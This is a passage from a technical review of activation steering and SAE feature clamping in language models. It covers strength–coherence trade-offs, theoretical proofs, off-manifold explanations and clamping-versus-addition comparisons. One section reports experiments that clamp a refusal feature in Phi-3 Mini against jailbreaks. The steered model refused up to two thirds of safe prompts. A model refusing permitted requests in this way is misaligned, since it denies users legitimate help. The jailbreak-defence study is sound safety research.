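The trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell sharply from the start and approached zero at the largest coefficients. The earlier layers in AxBench showed the same pattern. Since these results come from a different kind of direction and a finer rating scale, the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of SAE features or of the 0-to-2 ratings.

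The position of the peak varied with the behaviour and with the amount of data used to build the direction. A minority of behaviours, mostly to do with formatting, benefited from stronger steering, while those involving public figures did worst overall and lost quality at lower strengths. For a vegan persona, directions built from few examples peaked at lower coefficients, while with more examples the trait score kept growing as the coefficient rose. Averaging over more examples should reduce the noise in a direction, so more of the steering acts on the intended trait.

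The ranking of the categories is less certain than the shape of the curve, because two of Bas and Novak's results are difficult to reconcile. They report that in the coefficient sweep, characters and formatting styles reached the highest peaks and personality traits peaked lower. In their comparison with prompting, however, personality traits had the highest steered score, 90.8, against 67.1 for characters.

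Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. If these averages include the strongest coefficients, they overstate how much steering at a well-chosen coefficient harms the text. They still show that steering can make a response irrelevant to the user's question as easily as it can make it incoherent.

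Some concepts may have no useful steering strength. Bas and Novak cite Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that steering had little or no effect on many behaviours at any layer or strength they tried, and had the opposite of the intended effect on some.

All these curves come from 2024 models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Golden Gate Claude is a reason to suspect that a larger model can have a wider usable range of strengths, but it demonstrated only one hand-picked feature and has no published curve of this kind.

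### Costs that fluency scores miss

A response can be fluent and on topic but still wrong, and the overall AxBench score does not measure whether it is true. AxBench instructs its judge to base the instruction score only on whether the response is on topic, regardless of how informative it is, and to rate fluency without considering relevance.

Wu and colleagues, for example, asked the 9B model to explain natural selection while steering it at a factor of 4 with an SAE feature for positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The answer opens with "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and describes an event with enthusiastic participants and attendees. The judge gave it 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and the full 2 for fluency. Its overall score of 1.2 is far above the SAE average, even though its explanation of natural selection is false.

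The falling instruction score in AxBench is only indirect evidence that steering damages a model's abilities, because a model can stay on the topic of a maths problem and get the answer wrong, or wander off topic while still being able to solve it. Wu and colleagues treat the fall as evidence of such damage and say that it agrees with earlier findings, including those of a 2024 Anthropic study by Durmus and colleagues on steering features related to social bias. To find out whether steering has damaged a model's abilities, researchers need to run the steered model on tests with known answers.

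Soo and colleagues (2025) measured capability more directly in their work on Feature Guided Activation Additions, a method that uses SAE features to build steering vectors. According to Bas and Novak, Soo and colleagues found that steering scales below 50 could change behaviour while preserving capabilities, and that stronger interventions had increasing drawbacks. The threshold of 50 depends on how this method scales its vectors, so it doesn't apply to an α or a steering factor in the other studies.

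Capability can also suffer when the intervention works as intended. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* cites a 2024 study by O'Brien and colleagues in which SAE steering improved a targeted safety behaviour but degraded unrelated abilities. Measuring only the safety behaviour would have missed the degradation.

A test of general knowledge could miss a change in how a model treats its users. The *SteeringControl* (2025) benchmark tests for such side effects. It steers Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to change bias, harmful output or hallucination, and also measures behaviours the steering isn't meant to change, such as sycophancy and commonsense moral judgement. According to the paper, earlier studies mostly looked for side effects in truthfulness and reasoning, which left many other trade-offs unexamined.

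Researchers can also measure side effects inside the model, before they show up in any text. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* does this for 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment adds one unit of a feature's decoder vector at the last token of a short Wikipedia passage, and a second SAE at a later layer shows which other features changed.

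In the study's mathematical argument, a small push of strength α changes a later feature j by about α·gⱼ, where gⱼ is that feature's sensitivity to movement along d. The model's outputs change in the same way. The study counts a feature as disturbed if it changes by more than 0.05.

Suppose four later features have gⱼ values of 0.2, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. At α = 1, the first two count as disturbed. At α = 2, the third changes by 0.06 and also counts, and at α = 6 all four do. Increasing α therefore enlarges the existing side effects and also disturbs features that previously changed too little to count. This holds only while the changes stay roughly proportional to α, which is unlikely at the strengths where text breaks down.

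A weakness of the count is that some of the disturbance may be desirable. If a researcher strengthens a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, later features for San Francisco and suspension bridges should become more active. The count includes these along with any unrelated features that change.

The study's consistency score is the absolute cosine similarity between the change in next-token scores in each passage and the average change, so a score of 1 means the changes always lie along the same line. When features were tested on new passages, the groups at either extreme averaged between 0.5 and 0.6 in GPT-2 small, but only about 0.2 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the larger models, the same small push therefore had substantially different effects from one passage to the next. This fits with Louapre's results, in which a strength that suited one prompt could fail on another, although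 the pushes in this study were much gentler.

The purpose of the study was to find out whether researchers can predict such problems without steering anything. It used properties such as how close a feature's decoder direction lies to others in the dictionary, and how strongly the direction pushes on the next-token scores by itself. A statistical model trained on these properties ranked features it hadn't seen, and the study then compared those it predicted to be clean with those it predicted to be messy:

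| Model | Consistency, clean | Consistency, messy | Disturbed features per unit of effect, clean | Disturbed features per unit of effect, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The "unit of effect" is the size of the change in the next-token scores, so a feature doesn't look clean merely because it does very little. Llama showed the clearest reduction in disturbance, about a quarter, but no reliable difference in consistency. Pythia showed a gain in consistency but no reliable reduction in disturbance. In GPT-2 small, both differences were statistically significant, though the one for disturbance didn't survive the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Gemma, the clean group was if anything less consistent,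 and its small advantage in disturbance may partly reflect a difference in effect size.

The best predictor of side effects varied by model. In GPT-2 small it was crowding among decoder directions, while in Llama the direct push on next-token scores best predicted how many later features moved. A researcher with a new model or a new SAE would have to steer a sample of features and then refit the predictions.

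In GPT-2 small, the study repeated the comparison at α = 0.5, 1 and 2. The clean features stayed more consistent at all three strengths, but their advantage of disturbing fewer features per unit of effect weakened at α = 2. A feature that a researcher selects because it is clean at low strength may therefore lose part of that advantage at the strengths needed to change what the model writes.

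## Why does the text break down when activations are pushed too far?

Strong steering can make a few tokens so likely that the model writes little else. This has been proved for a simplified model, and it would happen even if every later layer worked perfectly. Strong steering can also give the later layers activations unlike any that occurred in training, which they may process badly. The evidence for this second effect is experimental and less direct. As the text grows, repetition may then make further repetition more likely, though this is mostly conjecture.

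### A model simple enough for proofs

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a model with no attention, MLPs or normalisation. It stores one vector h for each context, and a single matrix turns h into a score for every token. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The analysis assumes that:

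- each token belongs to exactly one concept
- all the tokens in a context belong to the same concept
- a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other
- the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly.

The paper acknowledges that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words. Its simplification makes it possible to study intervention strength on its own.

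Their steering vector v is the difference in means between contexts with the target concept and contexts without it. It need not have length 1, so α counts multiples of v here. Adding αv raises the score of each token z by αM(z), up to a constant that is the same for all tokens, where

M(z) = (average log-probability of z in contexts with the concept) − (average log-probability of z in contexts without it)

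When M is 2, the token is typically about 7.4 times (e²) as likely when the concept is present. The softmax exponentiates scores, so the steered probability of z is proportional to p·exp(αM), where p is its unsteered probability.

Suppose the prompt ends with "I feel", only three words can follow, and the researcher steers towards joy. The unsteered probabilities are 0.1 for "ecstatic", 0.3 for "happy" and 0.6 for "tired", and the values of M are 2, 1 and −1.

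| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "tired" | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

"Happy" is a joyful word and steering raises its score at every step, yet its probability peaks at about 0.47 near α = 0.83 and then falls. A token's probability P changes at the rate

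dP/dα = P·(M − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. As steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high M, M̄ rises, from −0.1 at α = 0 towards 2. "Happy" gains only until M̄ passes its own M of 1. After that, "ecstatic" takes probability from it faster than it can take probability from "tired".

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability follows such a bump, except for tokens with the highest M, whose probability keeps rising, and those with the lowest, whose probability keeps falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower values of α than tokens inside it. The total probability of the target concept follows an S-curve, as in the last column of the table. The probability of concepts with neither the highest nor the lowest values of M eventually falls to zero, according to the paper's formula, although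 its commentary describes them as returning to their unsteered probability.

As α increases in this model, the concept remains but the wording becomes less varied. If the model drew every word from the probabilities in the table, the chance of drawing "ecstatic" ten times in a row would be about 3% at α = 2 and 59% at α = 4.

### Why a useful range exists

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure damage by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token in ordinary text. For small α, they prove that it grows as

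½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, where the curve is flat. The gain in the concept's probability does have such a term.

In the example, steering at α = 0.1 raises the probability of a joyful word by 0.055 and the cross-entropy by 0.007. At α = 0.2, the increases are 0.112 and 0.027. Doubling a small strength therefore about doubles the effect and quadruples the damage, so weak steering does little damage relative to its effect. At high strengths, further steering adds much more damage but little effect. Between α = 2 and α = 4, the probability of a joyful word rises by only 0.01, since it is already close to 1, while the increase in cross-entropy over the unsteered model grows from 2.2 to 6.2.

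A token's probability can rise linearly without a visible change in the text. If it goes from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, a reader of a few hundred answers won't notice. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that measures based on sampled text can look flat for this reason. This could partly explain why weak steering had no visible effect in the Eiffel Tower experiment on Llama.

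Cross-entropy on ordinary text can also rise while the model's writing stays coherent, as it would if the model worked a graceful mention of the Eiffel Tower into every answer. The claim that steering always does some damage depends on perfect training. A real model has not learned every probability exactly, so a slight push could improve its predictions on some texts.

The theorems cover difference-of-means vectors, not SAE features, which the paper leaves to future work. In the simplified model, the algebra behind the bump and the quadratic loss would work for any direction if M(z) were replaced by how much that direction raises the score of token z. The guarantee that steering favours exactly the tokens of the intended concept would not carry over, because its proof depends on how v is built, so an SAE feature could favour tokens that have little to do with its label.

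### The large-strength limit

Cross-entropy keeps rising with α in the simplified model, but it levels off in a real transformer because the transformer normalises its activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for the standard design, in which each attention or MLP layer rescales its input to a standard length before processing it.

The added αv stays in the residual stream up to the last layer. Each later component receives a rescaled input, so what it adds to the stream is bounded, however large α becomes. The final vector is therefore αv plus a bounded remainder. The model rescales this vector before computing the token scores, so only its direction affects them. As α grows, that direction approaches the direction of v.

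The two tokens from the earlier example had activations (3, 4) and (−1, 4), which become (0.60, 0.80) and (−0.24, 0.97) when rescaled to length 1. Adding 5 to the first coordinate before rescaling gives (0.89, 0.45) and (0.71, 0.71). Adding 100 gives (0.999, 0.039) and (0.999, 0.040), which almost eliminates the difference between the two tokens.

In the limit of large α, neither the prompt nor the text written so far affects the next token. The model draws every token from the same distribution, and if one token dominates that distribution, the model repeats it over and over. The predictions no longer change with α, so the cross-entropy stops rising.

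This proof requires only a nonzero vector, so it also applies to an SAE decoder direction, unlike the theorems about concepts. It may also explain why the Eiffel Tower feature produced a long row of the letter E at high strength. If the tokenizer splits "Eiffel" into fragments, a model whose next token no longer depends on its previous output would keep repeating the first fragment.

However, text usually breaks down at strengths far below this limit. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, answers were already failing at α = 10, when the typical activation had a norm of about 15. If the feature's direction was roughly at right angles to h, the original activation was still the larger part of the sum, and the later layers had yet to add more. At that strength, the steering vector swamping the original activation can't be the whole explanation.

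### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B generated 500 texts expressing it. In the main experiments, the model being tested generated the 500 comparison texts from an empty prompt.

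To check the bump, they tracked the eight tokens most likely at α = 200. As α increased, the probability of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while that of a few rose throughout. With steering at middle or late layers, the tokens that ended up most likely were usually related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy or "cardiovascular" and "neurological" for medicine. This fits the explanation that steering simply makes a few tokens too likely.

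Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, rose in all the models as the strength α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths. This pattern is the best-supported of the predictions.

The S-curve held less reliably. The team generated 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength, and a judge model decided whether each answer expressed the concept. The judge counted any related word, even in nonsensical text, so the curve measures whether the concept was present, not whether the steering was usable. In the appendix, the team calls the prediction "more often true than false". Harder concepts such as lying gave messier curves than joy. In some cases, a punctuation mark became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the concept disappeared from the text.

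When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the concept seemed to appear early, dip and then return. Part of this deviation came from the judge, which had counted words like "cold" and "sad" in the early answers as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed most of the early peak.

Two other deviations suggest that the layers omitted from the simplified model matter. When the team steered early layers, the winning tokens were less often related to the concept. When it steered the final layer, the winning tokens were those with the most extreme M, but this was not generally true for intermediate layers. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the curves better than it predicts which tokens will win. The more layers there are between the intervention and the output, the more they can change the intervention's effect.

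### Activation plateaus

Later layers don't respond in proportion to a change in h. In *Interim Research Report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took an activation from an early layer of GPT-2 small, at the last token of a ten-token passage, and rotated it towards a random direction while keeping its length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately. Real activations seem to sit on plateaus where small disturbances have little effect.

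Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, describe a related pattern between two inputs. As an activation moves from one to the other, little changes downstream for most of the way, except for a rapid switch somewhere in the middle. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement, which suggests that the layers gradually reduce the disturbance.

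Plateaus would give steering a threshold that the simplified model lacks. A weak push would have little effect on the later layers, and any push strong enough to change the text would move the activation out of the region where those layers behave stably. The effect and the damage would therefore start at about the same strength, as they did for the Eiffel Tower feature. That feature's threshold of 7 to 9, against a norm of 15, corresponds to a rotation of 25 to 31 degrees, again assuming a right angle. This is not far from 40 degrees, but the match may be a coincidence, because the model, the layer and the kind of direction are all different and the experiment steered more than one token.

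The plateaus have been measured, but the explanation for them is still a hypothesis. Heimersheim and Mendel expected them because superposition causes constant slight interference between features, which a model would need to suppress. But any model that gives correct answers across small variations in ordinary input should have something like a plateau, with or without superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that the result may show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

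A second finding in the report, that the model reacts sooner to movement towards another real activation than to random movement, is now doubtful. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline for the random directions, and according to an update to the report, baseline effects may account for much of the difference.

Steering can also create combinations of features that never occur together, such as when a model writes a soup recipe with the bridge feature at ten times its maximum. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) offers indirect evidence that combinations matter. It built artificial activations from SAE features. One version matched real activations in the number of features and the similarity of their directions. Across 1,000 disturbances, the artificial activations did not show the plateaus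 that real ones have.

So a realistic number of features isn't enough to make the model respond to an activation as it would to a natural one. The cause could be the combination of features, their strengths, or the lack of the reconstruction error that an intervention on a real activation would keep. The study also didn't generate text, so it is still conjecture that unnatural combinations lead to broken sentences.

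### Is "off-distribution" the explanation?

Researchers often describe this in terms of a manifold, the curved region of activation space that ordinary text occupies. Strong steering pushes h off the manifold, and the later layers produce bad output because they learned to process only activations that lie on it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this idea to model the loss of capability mathematically, but it assumes both that the manifold exists and that validity declines away from it.

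*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that an activation shifted by a random steering vector almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a random shift will miss all of them. Because the result holds for tiny shifts that do no visible harm as well as for large ones, it can't explain why text breaks down at one strength and not at another. An explanation must also consider how far the shifted activation is from those that prompts produce.

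The best evidence that unnatural activations cause the breakdown comes from an attempt to repair steered activations. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from Llama models, so that it learned to turn random noise into realistic activations. After steering, they mixed the altered activation with an equal share of noise and used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This moves the activation back towards natural ones while keeping much of what the steering added.

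In a test with 500 randomly chosen SAE features on Llama 8B, the correction gave higher concept scores at the same level of fluency, so it wasn't just weakening the steering. In one example, a feature for scientific testing methods made the uncorrected model keep repeating "the determination of the method", while the corrected model wrote a complete, if odd, sentence about official testing methods.

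A separate test of sentiment steering on a smaller Llama model also supports the off-distribution explanation. Diffusion models trained with more compute had learned the natural activations more accurately, and they improved the steering more. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation, which is where the explanation predicts the most damage.

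Even so, the correction only reduced the trade-off and did not remove it. When the team steered towards an evil persona, a coefficient of 3 with the correction was as fluent as a coefficient of 2 without it, but both scored only 34 out of 100. The diffusion model also processes one token at a time, so it can make an activation typical of text in general without making it fit the passage the language model is writing.

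*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) changes the model so that its later layers keep only the strongest entries of a sparse code and can discard unnatural components. As the intervention got stronger, fluency declined more slowly than in an ordinary transformer, and the concept score peaked at about 0.23, compared with 0.18. But the two models also differ in other ways, and the paper presents the off-manifold explanation only as a possibility.

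Some experiments steer along the manifold of natural activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses questions such as "What day comes four days after Monday?" It moves activations from one day to another in 50 steps, along either a straight line or a curve fitted to natural activations. The answers changed smoothly and in order along the curve, while the straight line led to outputs far from the natural ones.

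This is geometrically plausible. If the seven days were evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, in a region that doesn't correspond to any day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar contrast when it steered a model's predictions about a range of numbers. In both studies, the concept has an order that researchers can fit a curve to. It is much less clear what curve to follow for a single SAE feature, such as one for the Eiffel Tower.

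The direction of a steering vector matters as well as how far it pushes activations from their natural range. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) looks for directions in which a tiny change to the steering vector causes a large, erratic change in behaviour. Removing these sharp components typically shortened a vector by less than 3% and barely changed its direction, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.974. Yet the curvature of the response along the vector, a measure of how unstable the behaviour is, fell by a median factor of 4 across 36 conditions. Steering along the sharp directions alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs. These results measure control rather than fluency, but they show that two vectors can move activations nearly the same distance and differ greatly in reliability.

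The simplified model gives another reason for caution. It still ends up repeating one word, even though it has no later layers that could mishandle an unnatural activation. Pulling activations back to the manifold could stop this repetition only by also weakening the push towards the favoured tokens.

### What preserving the norm repairs

The increase in the activation's norm is unlikely to be the main problem. At the best strength for the Eiffel Tower feature, adding a vector of norm 8.5 at right angles to an activation of norm 15 makes the activation only 15% longer, and each layer rescales its input before processing it. Still, being unusually long is the simplest way for an activation to be off-distribution, and some methods restore the original norm after steering.

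In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the length of activations from their direction in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic text with difference-of-means vectors. Classifiers given only an activation's direction detected the concepts about as well as classifiers given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance.

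The experiments measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, on Wikipedia text. Restoring the original norms after adding the same vector to every token hardly changed the results. But when every token was moved to the same angle with the steering direction, restoring the norm at high strength raised perplexity far more than leaving the activation longer, and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell. At a cosine of 0.7 with the steering direction, making the activation 20% longer than the original cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steering task stayed within about 2.5 percentage points.

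If an activation starts at right angles to the steering direction, adding enough of that direction to bring their cosine to 0.7 makes the activation 1.4 times as long and leaves its other contents unchanged. Restoring the original norm then shrinks everything in the activation, including the information from the prompt, to 71% of its former size. If the norm may end up 20% above the original, the information from the prompt shrinks only to 86%.

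Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that a fixed norm leaves too little capacity for the rest of the context. The rescaling before each layer complicates this explanation, because the next layer receives the same direction whatever the norm. The norm probably matters because later layers add their own outputs to the stream, and these turn a short vector further than a long one. It is less clear why restoring the norm was harmless when every token received the same addition. The reason may be that a fixed addition turns long activations less than short ones, whereas a fixed angle changes all of them a lot.

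*Angular Steering* (2025) argues for rotating activations instead of adding to them, because a rotation affects only two directions and so limits interference with other features. But addition affects only one direction, so if rotation does preserve coherence better, the reason must be something else, such as direct control of the angle.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) restores the norm and also keeps the component along the steering direction within a set range. It reports a consistent and sizeable benefit, but it tests the two repairs only together. Given Aparin and Gaintseva's results, the limit on the component is the more likely source of the gain. Restoring the norm corrects an activation's length but not its unusual direction.

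### Repetition that feeds on itself

All the proofs above and most of the measurements concern a single prediction from a fixed context. During generation, each new token becomes part of the context for the next. Language models tend to continue a repetition that has already started, because repeated phrases in ordinary text often continue.

Steering can amplify this tendency. In the three-word example at α = 1, "ecstatic" has a steered probability of 0.42. If writing "ecstatic" once raises its unsteered probability from 0.10 to 0.30, and the probabilities of the other two words fall in proportion, its steered probability rises to 0.73. If a second occurrence raises the unsteered probability to 0.50, the steered probability reaches 0.87. A strength that looks moderate on the first token can therefore lead to a loop a few words later.

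The effect of steering may also build up. When the researcher steers every token, each new token receives its own push and also takes in information through attention from earlier tokens that were already steered. *A Coin Flip Per Token* describes activations drifting in norm or direction as the text goes on and links this drift to repetition and declining fluency.

Looping output is well documented, but the repetition alone doesn't show which mechanism caused it. A model close to the large-strength limit would repeat one token because it has stopped responding to its context, whereas a self-reinforcing loop depends on the context. Turning off the steering partway through a loop, and removing its effect on the stored activations of earlier tokens, would help distinguish the two. If the repetition continued, the text already generated would be sustaining it.

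## Does clamping work better than adding?

Nobody has settled whether clamping works better than adding. Two studies compared the two methods on the same SAE features. AxBench found clamping worse on average, and the Eiffel Tower experiment found it better. The most famous successes of feature steering used clamping, with no additive version for comparison. The two methods make nearly the same change to most tokens, so a large difference in their results needs explaining.

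### The Claude 3 Sonnet experiments

To check their feature labels, Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position and left the reconstruction error unchanged. They clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation. They also clamped a feature that fires on transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. When they set it to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have.

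When the team clamped the code-error feature to a large positive value on a correct program, the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted what the program would have produced without the bug. When they also added `>>>`, which Python shows before a new line of code, to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the program correctly. The team calls this last result delicate because it depends on the details of the prompt.

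These results are good evidence for the feature labels but provide little evidence about whether clamping works better than adding. Templeton and colleagues note that the bridge and transit features were inactive in the contexts where they intervened. Clamping and adding are identical when a feature is inactive, and at such high strengths they differ little even when it is active, so adding would very probably have worked too.

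Clamping and adding differ more when the clamp is negative and the feature is active. Suppose the code-error feature is at its maximum on a buggy line. Clamping it to −5 times the maximum moves h back by six times the maximum, while adding −5 times the maximum moves it back by five. The more active the feature already is, the further a negative clamp moves h and the less a high positive clamp does.

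The paper compares clamping with addition once, but the two methods also used different directions. The team took seven cases where clamping a feature had worked. For each, they built a steering vector from one or two positive and negative example texts, added it to the activations, and tuned its strength by hand. The added vectors worked about as well as clamping in two cases and gave no useful steering in the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. The comparison favoured clamping because the team had picked the cases where clamping worked. A vector built from so few examples could also be a poor direction.

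### The cost of clamping a refusal feature

Templeton and colleagues showed the effects of clamping but did not measure its side effects. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They wanted the model to refuse harmful requests more often, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying.

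To find a feature for refusal, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features fired while it refused. Fewer than 100 features fired on at least two tokens. They clamped candidates to 12 and measured refusals on 250 questions from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. Feature 22373, from a TopK SAE on the residual stream after the sixth layer, raised refusals most consistently.

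The main tests clamped this feature to 10 or 12 in raw activation units. The table also gives results for the unsteered model with a system prompt that told it to consider safety before answering.

| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
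| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Clamping made the model safer, but at a clamp value of 12 the model refused two thirds of the safe prompts and its maths score fell by more than half. Raising the value from 10 to 12 lowered the MMLU score by over 22 points. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The model never refused a benchmark question, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. The system prompt stopped more of the multi-turn attacks than clamping did and barely lowered the knowledge and maths scores, but it stopped far fewer of the single unsafe prompts.

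O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities. The clamping rule may also contribute to the damage to those abilities. The refusal feature should be barely active on a maths problem, so the clamp moves h by nearly the full 10 or 12 units on every token. It moves h less on a harmful request, where refusal is needed, because the feature is already active. This is a reason to intervene only on suspicious prompts, an approach that O'Brien and colleagues mention from earlier work on steering vectors. Adding the same amount would move h just as far on the maths problem, so the damage doesn't favour addition over clamping.

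### Two direct comparisons

In AxBench, clamping scored worse than adding on average across the two Gemma models and their layers. Clamping scored higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, while adding scored about the same on both. Two model sizes are too few to show that clamping improves with scale. One-sided clamping scored about the same as ordinary clamping, as expected for clamps set above the feature's maximum activation, since these almost never lower it.

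In the Eiffel Tower experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, clamping the feature instead of adding it raised the judge's concept score and the share of answers that contained the word "Eiffel", with no loss of fluency or instruction-following. The clamping test used the same feature and strength (8.5) as the additive test, with answers of up to 512 tokens.

Clamping did better than addition even at 8.5, the strength chosen as best for addition. However, the comparison used one feature for one easy concept, and the scores varied a lot between prompts. The experiment then lowered the sampling temperature, which makes the model's word choices less random, and penalised tokens that had already appeared. Fluency improved, but those gains came from the generation settings, and a separate test would be needed to see whether addition benefits too.

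### Why the results might disagree

At the same strength, clamping and adding differ only by the feature's existing activation. Suppose the Eiffel Tower feature fires on 2% of the tokens in an answer, with an average activation of 3 on those tokens. Adding 8.5 moves every token by 8.5, while clamping at 8.5 moves the tokens by 8.44 on average. The difference could still matter because it falls on the tokens about the tower. But most AxBench instructions are unrelated to the concept being steered, so the feature should be inactive over most of the text. This makes a large gap between clamping and adding surprising.

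One possible cause is the clamping formula printed in AxBench, which leaves out the encoder's bias and activation function. If the experiments followed it literally, they subtracted the raw dot product of h with the encoder weights, which is rarely zero even when the concept is absent. The clamp would then have moved every token by a different and partly arbitrary amount. The code that produced the scores may still be correct, and checking it could show whether it is.

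The choice of strengths could also favour one mode. A feature's usable range can be much narrower than the gaps between factors in a wide list, such as the one AxBench gives for clamping. The Eiffel Tower feature, for instance, worked only between about 1.5 and 2.1 times its maximum. If two modes use different lists, the one with more values in the usable range has an advantage unrelated to the edit itself. A fair comparison would search each mode's strengths equally finely and report the best result from each mode for every feature.

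Wrong feature labels don't explain why clamping scored lower than adding in AxBench, because they should hurt both methods. If a feature labelled "baseball" really stands for scoreboards, neither adding nor clamping it will produce much baseball. Wrong labels can explain why all the SAE scores in AxBench are low. AxBench took its concepts from automatic labels, and Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) blame frequent labelling errors for weak SAE interventions. Such errors would also tend to hide a difference between clamping and adding.

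Jørgensen and Hansen showed how much feature selection can matter. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a feature that fired often in posts with the tag and seldom in posts without it. They then removed features that scored badly on a measure meant to predict steering ability, and kept the 50 best matches.

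Jørgensen and Hansen clamped these features in Gemma 2 9B at layer 17 or 32, trying 20 strengths on 20 instructions for each feature. They used some of the responses to choose the best strength and the rest to score it. Clamping came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting still did better. They had tuned their selection method only on layer 32, so they could use layer 17 to test whether it carried over to another layer.

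The result suggests that clamping itself didn't cause the low AxBench scores, but the two tests aren't equally difficult. AxBench fixed its concepts in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only those for which they had found a promising feature. Their tags are also mostly concrete topics, which are easier to mention than some of AxBench's vague labels. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but its headline results used the best factor for each concept. Tuning therefore probably explains less of the improvement than better features do.

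The type of SAE seems a less likely explanation. AxBench used SAEs with many active features per token, and Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparser SAEs steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen found that both sparser and denser SAEs could work. But they steered only by clamping, so their study doesn't show whether the same features would steer as well with addition.

### Does clamping help by capping active features?

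The write-up of the Eiffel Tower experiment proposes two reasons for the result. One is that clamping stops the feature from becoming too strong once the model has mentioned the tower. With addition, the feature's total strength could reach about 13.3 on a token where it is already at its maximum, and adding that much to every token had produced gibberish in the earlier sweep.

If the cap were the explanation, clamping should mainly improve fluency and reduce repetition. In the experiment, the concept score rose and fluency did not clearly improve. This is evidence against that explanation, but it is not decisive, because the scores were noisy and very strong steering had also reduced the concept score.

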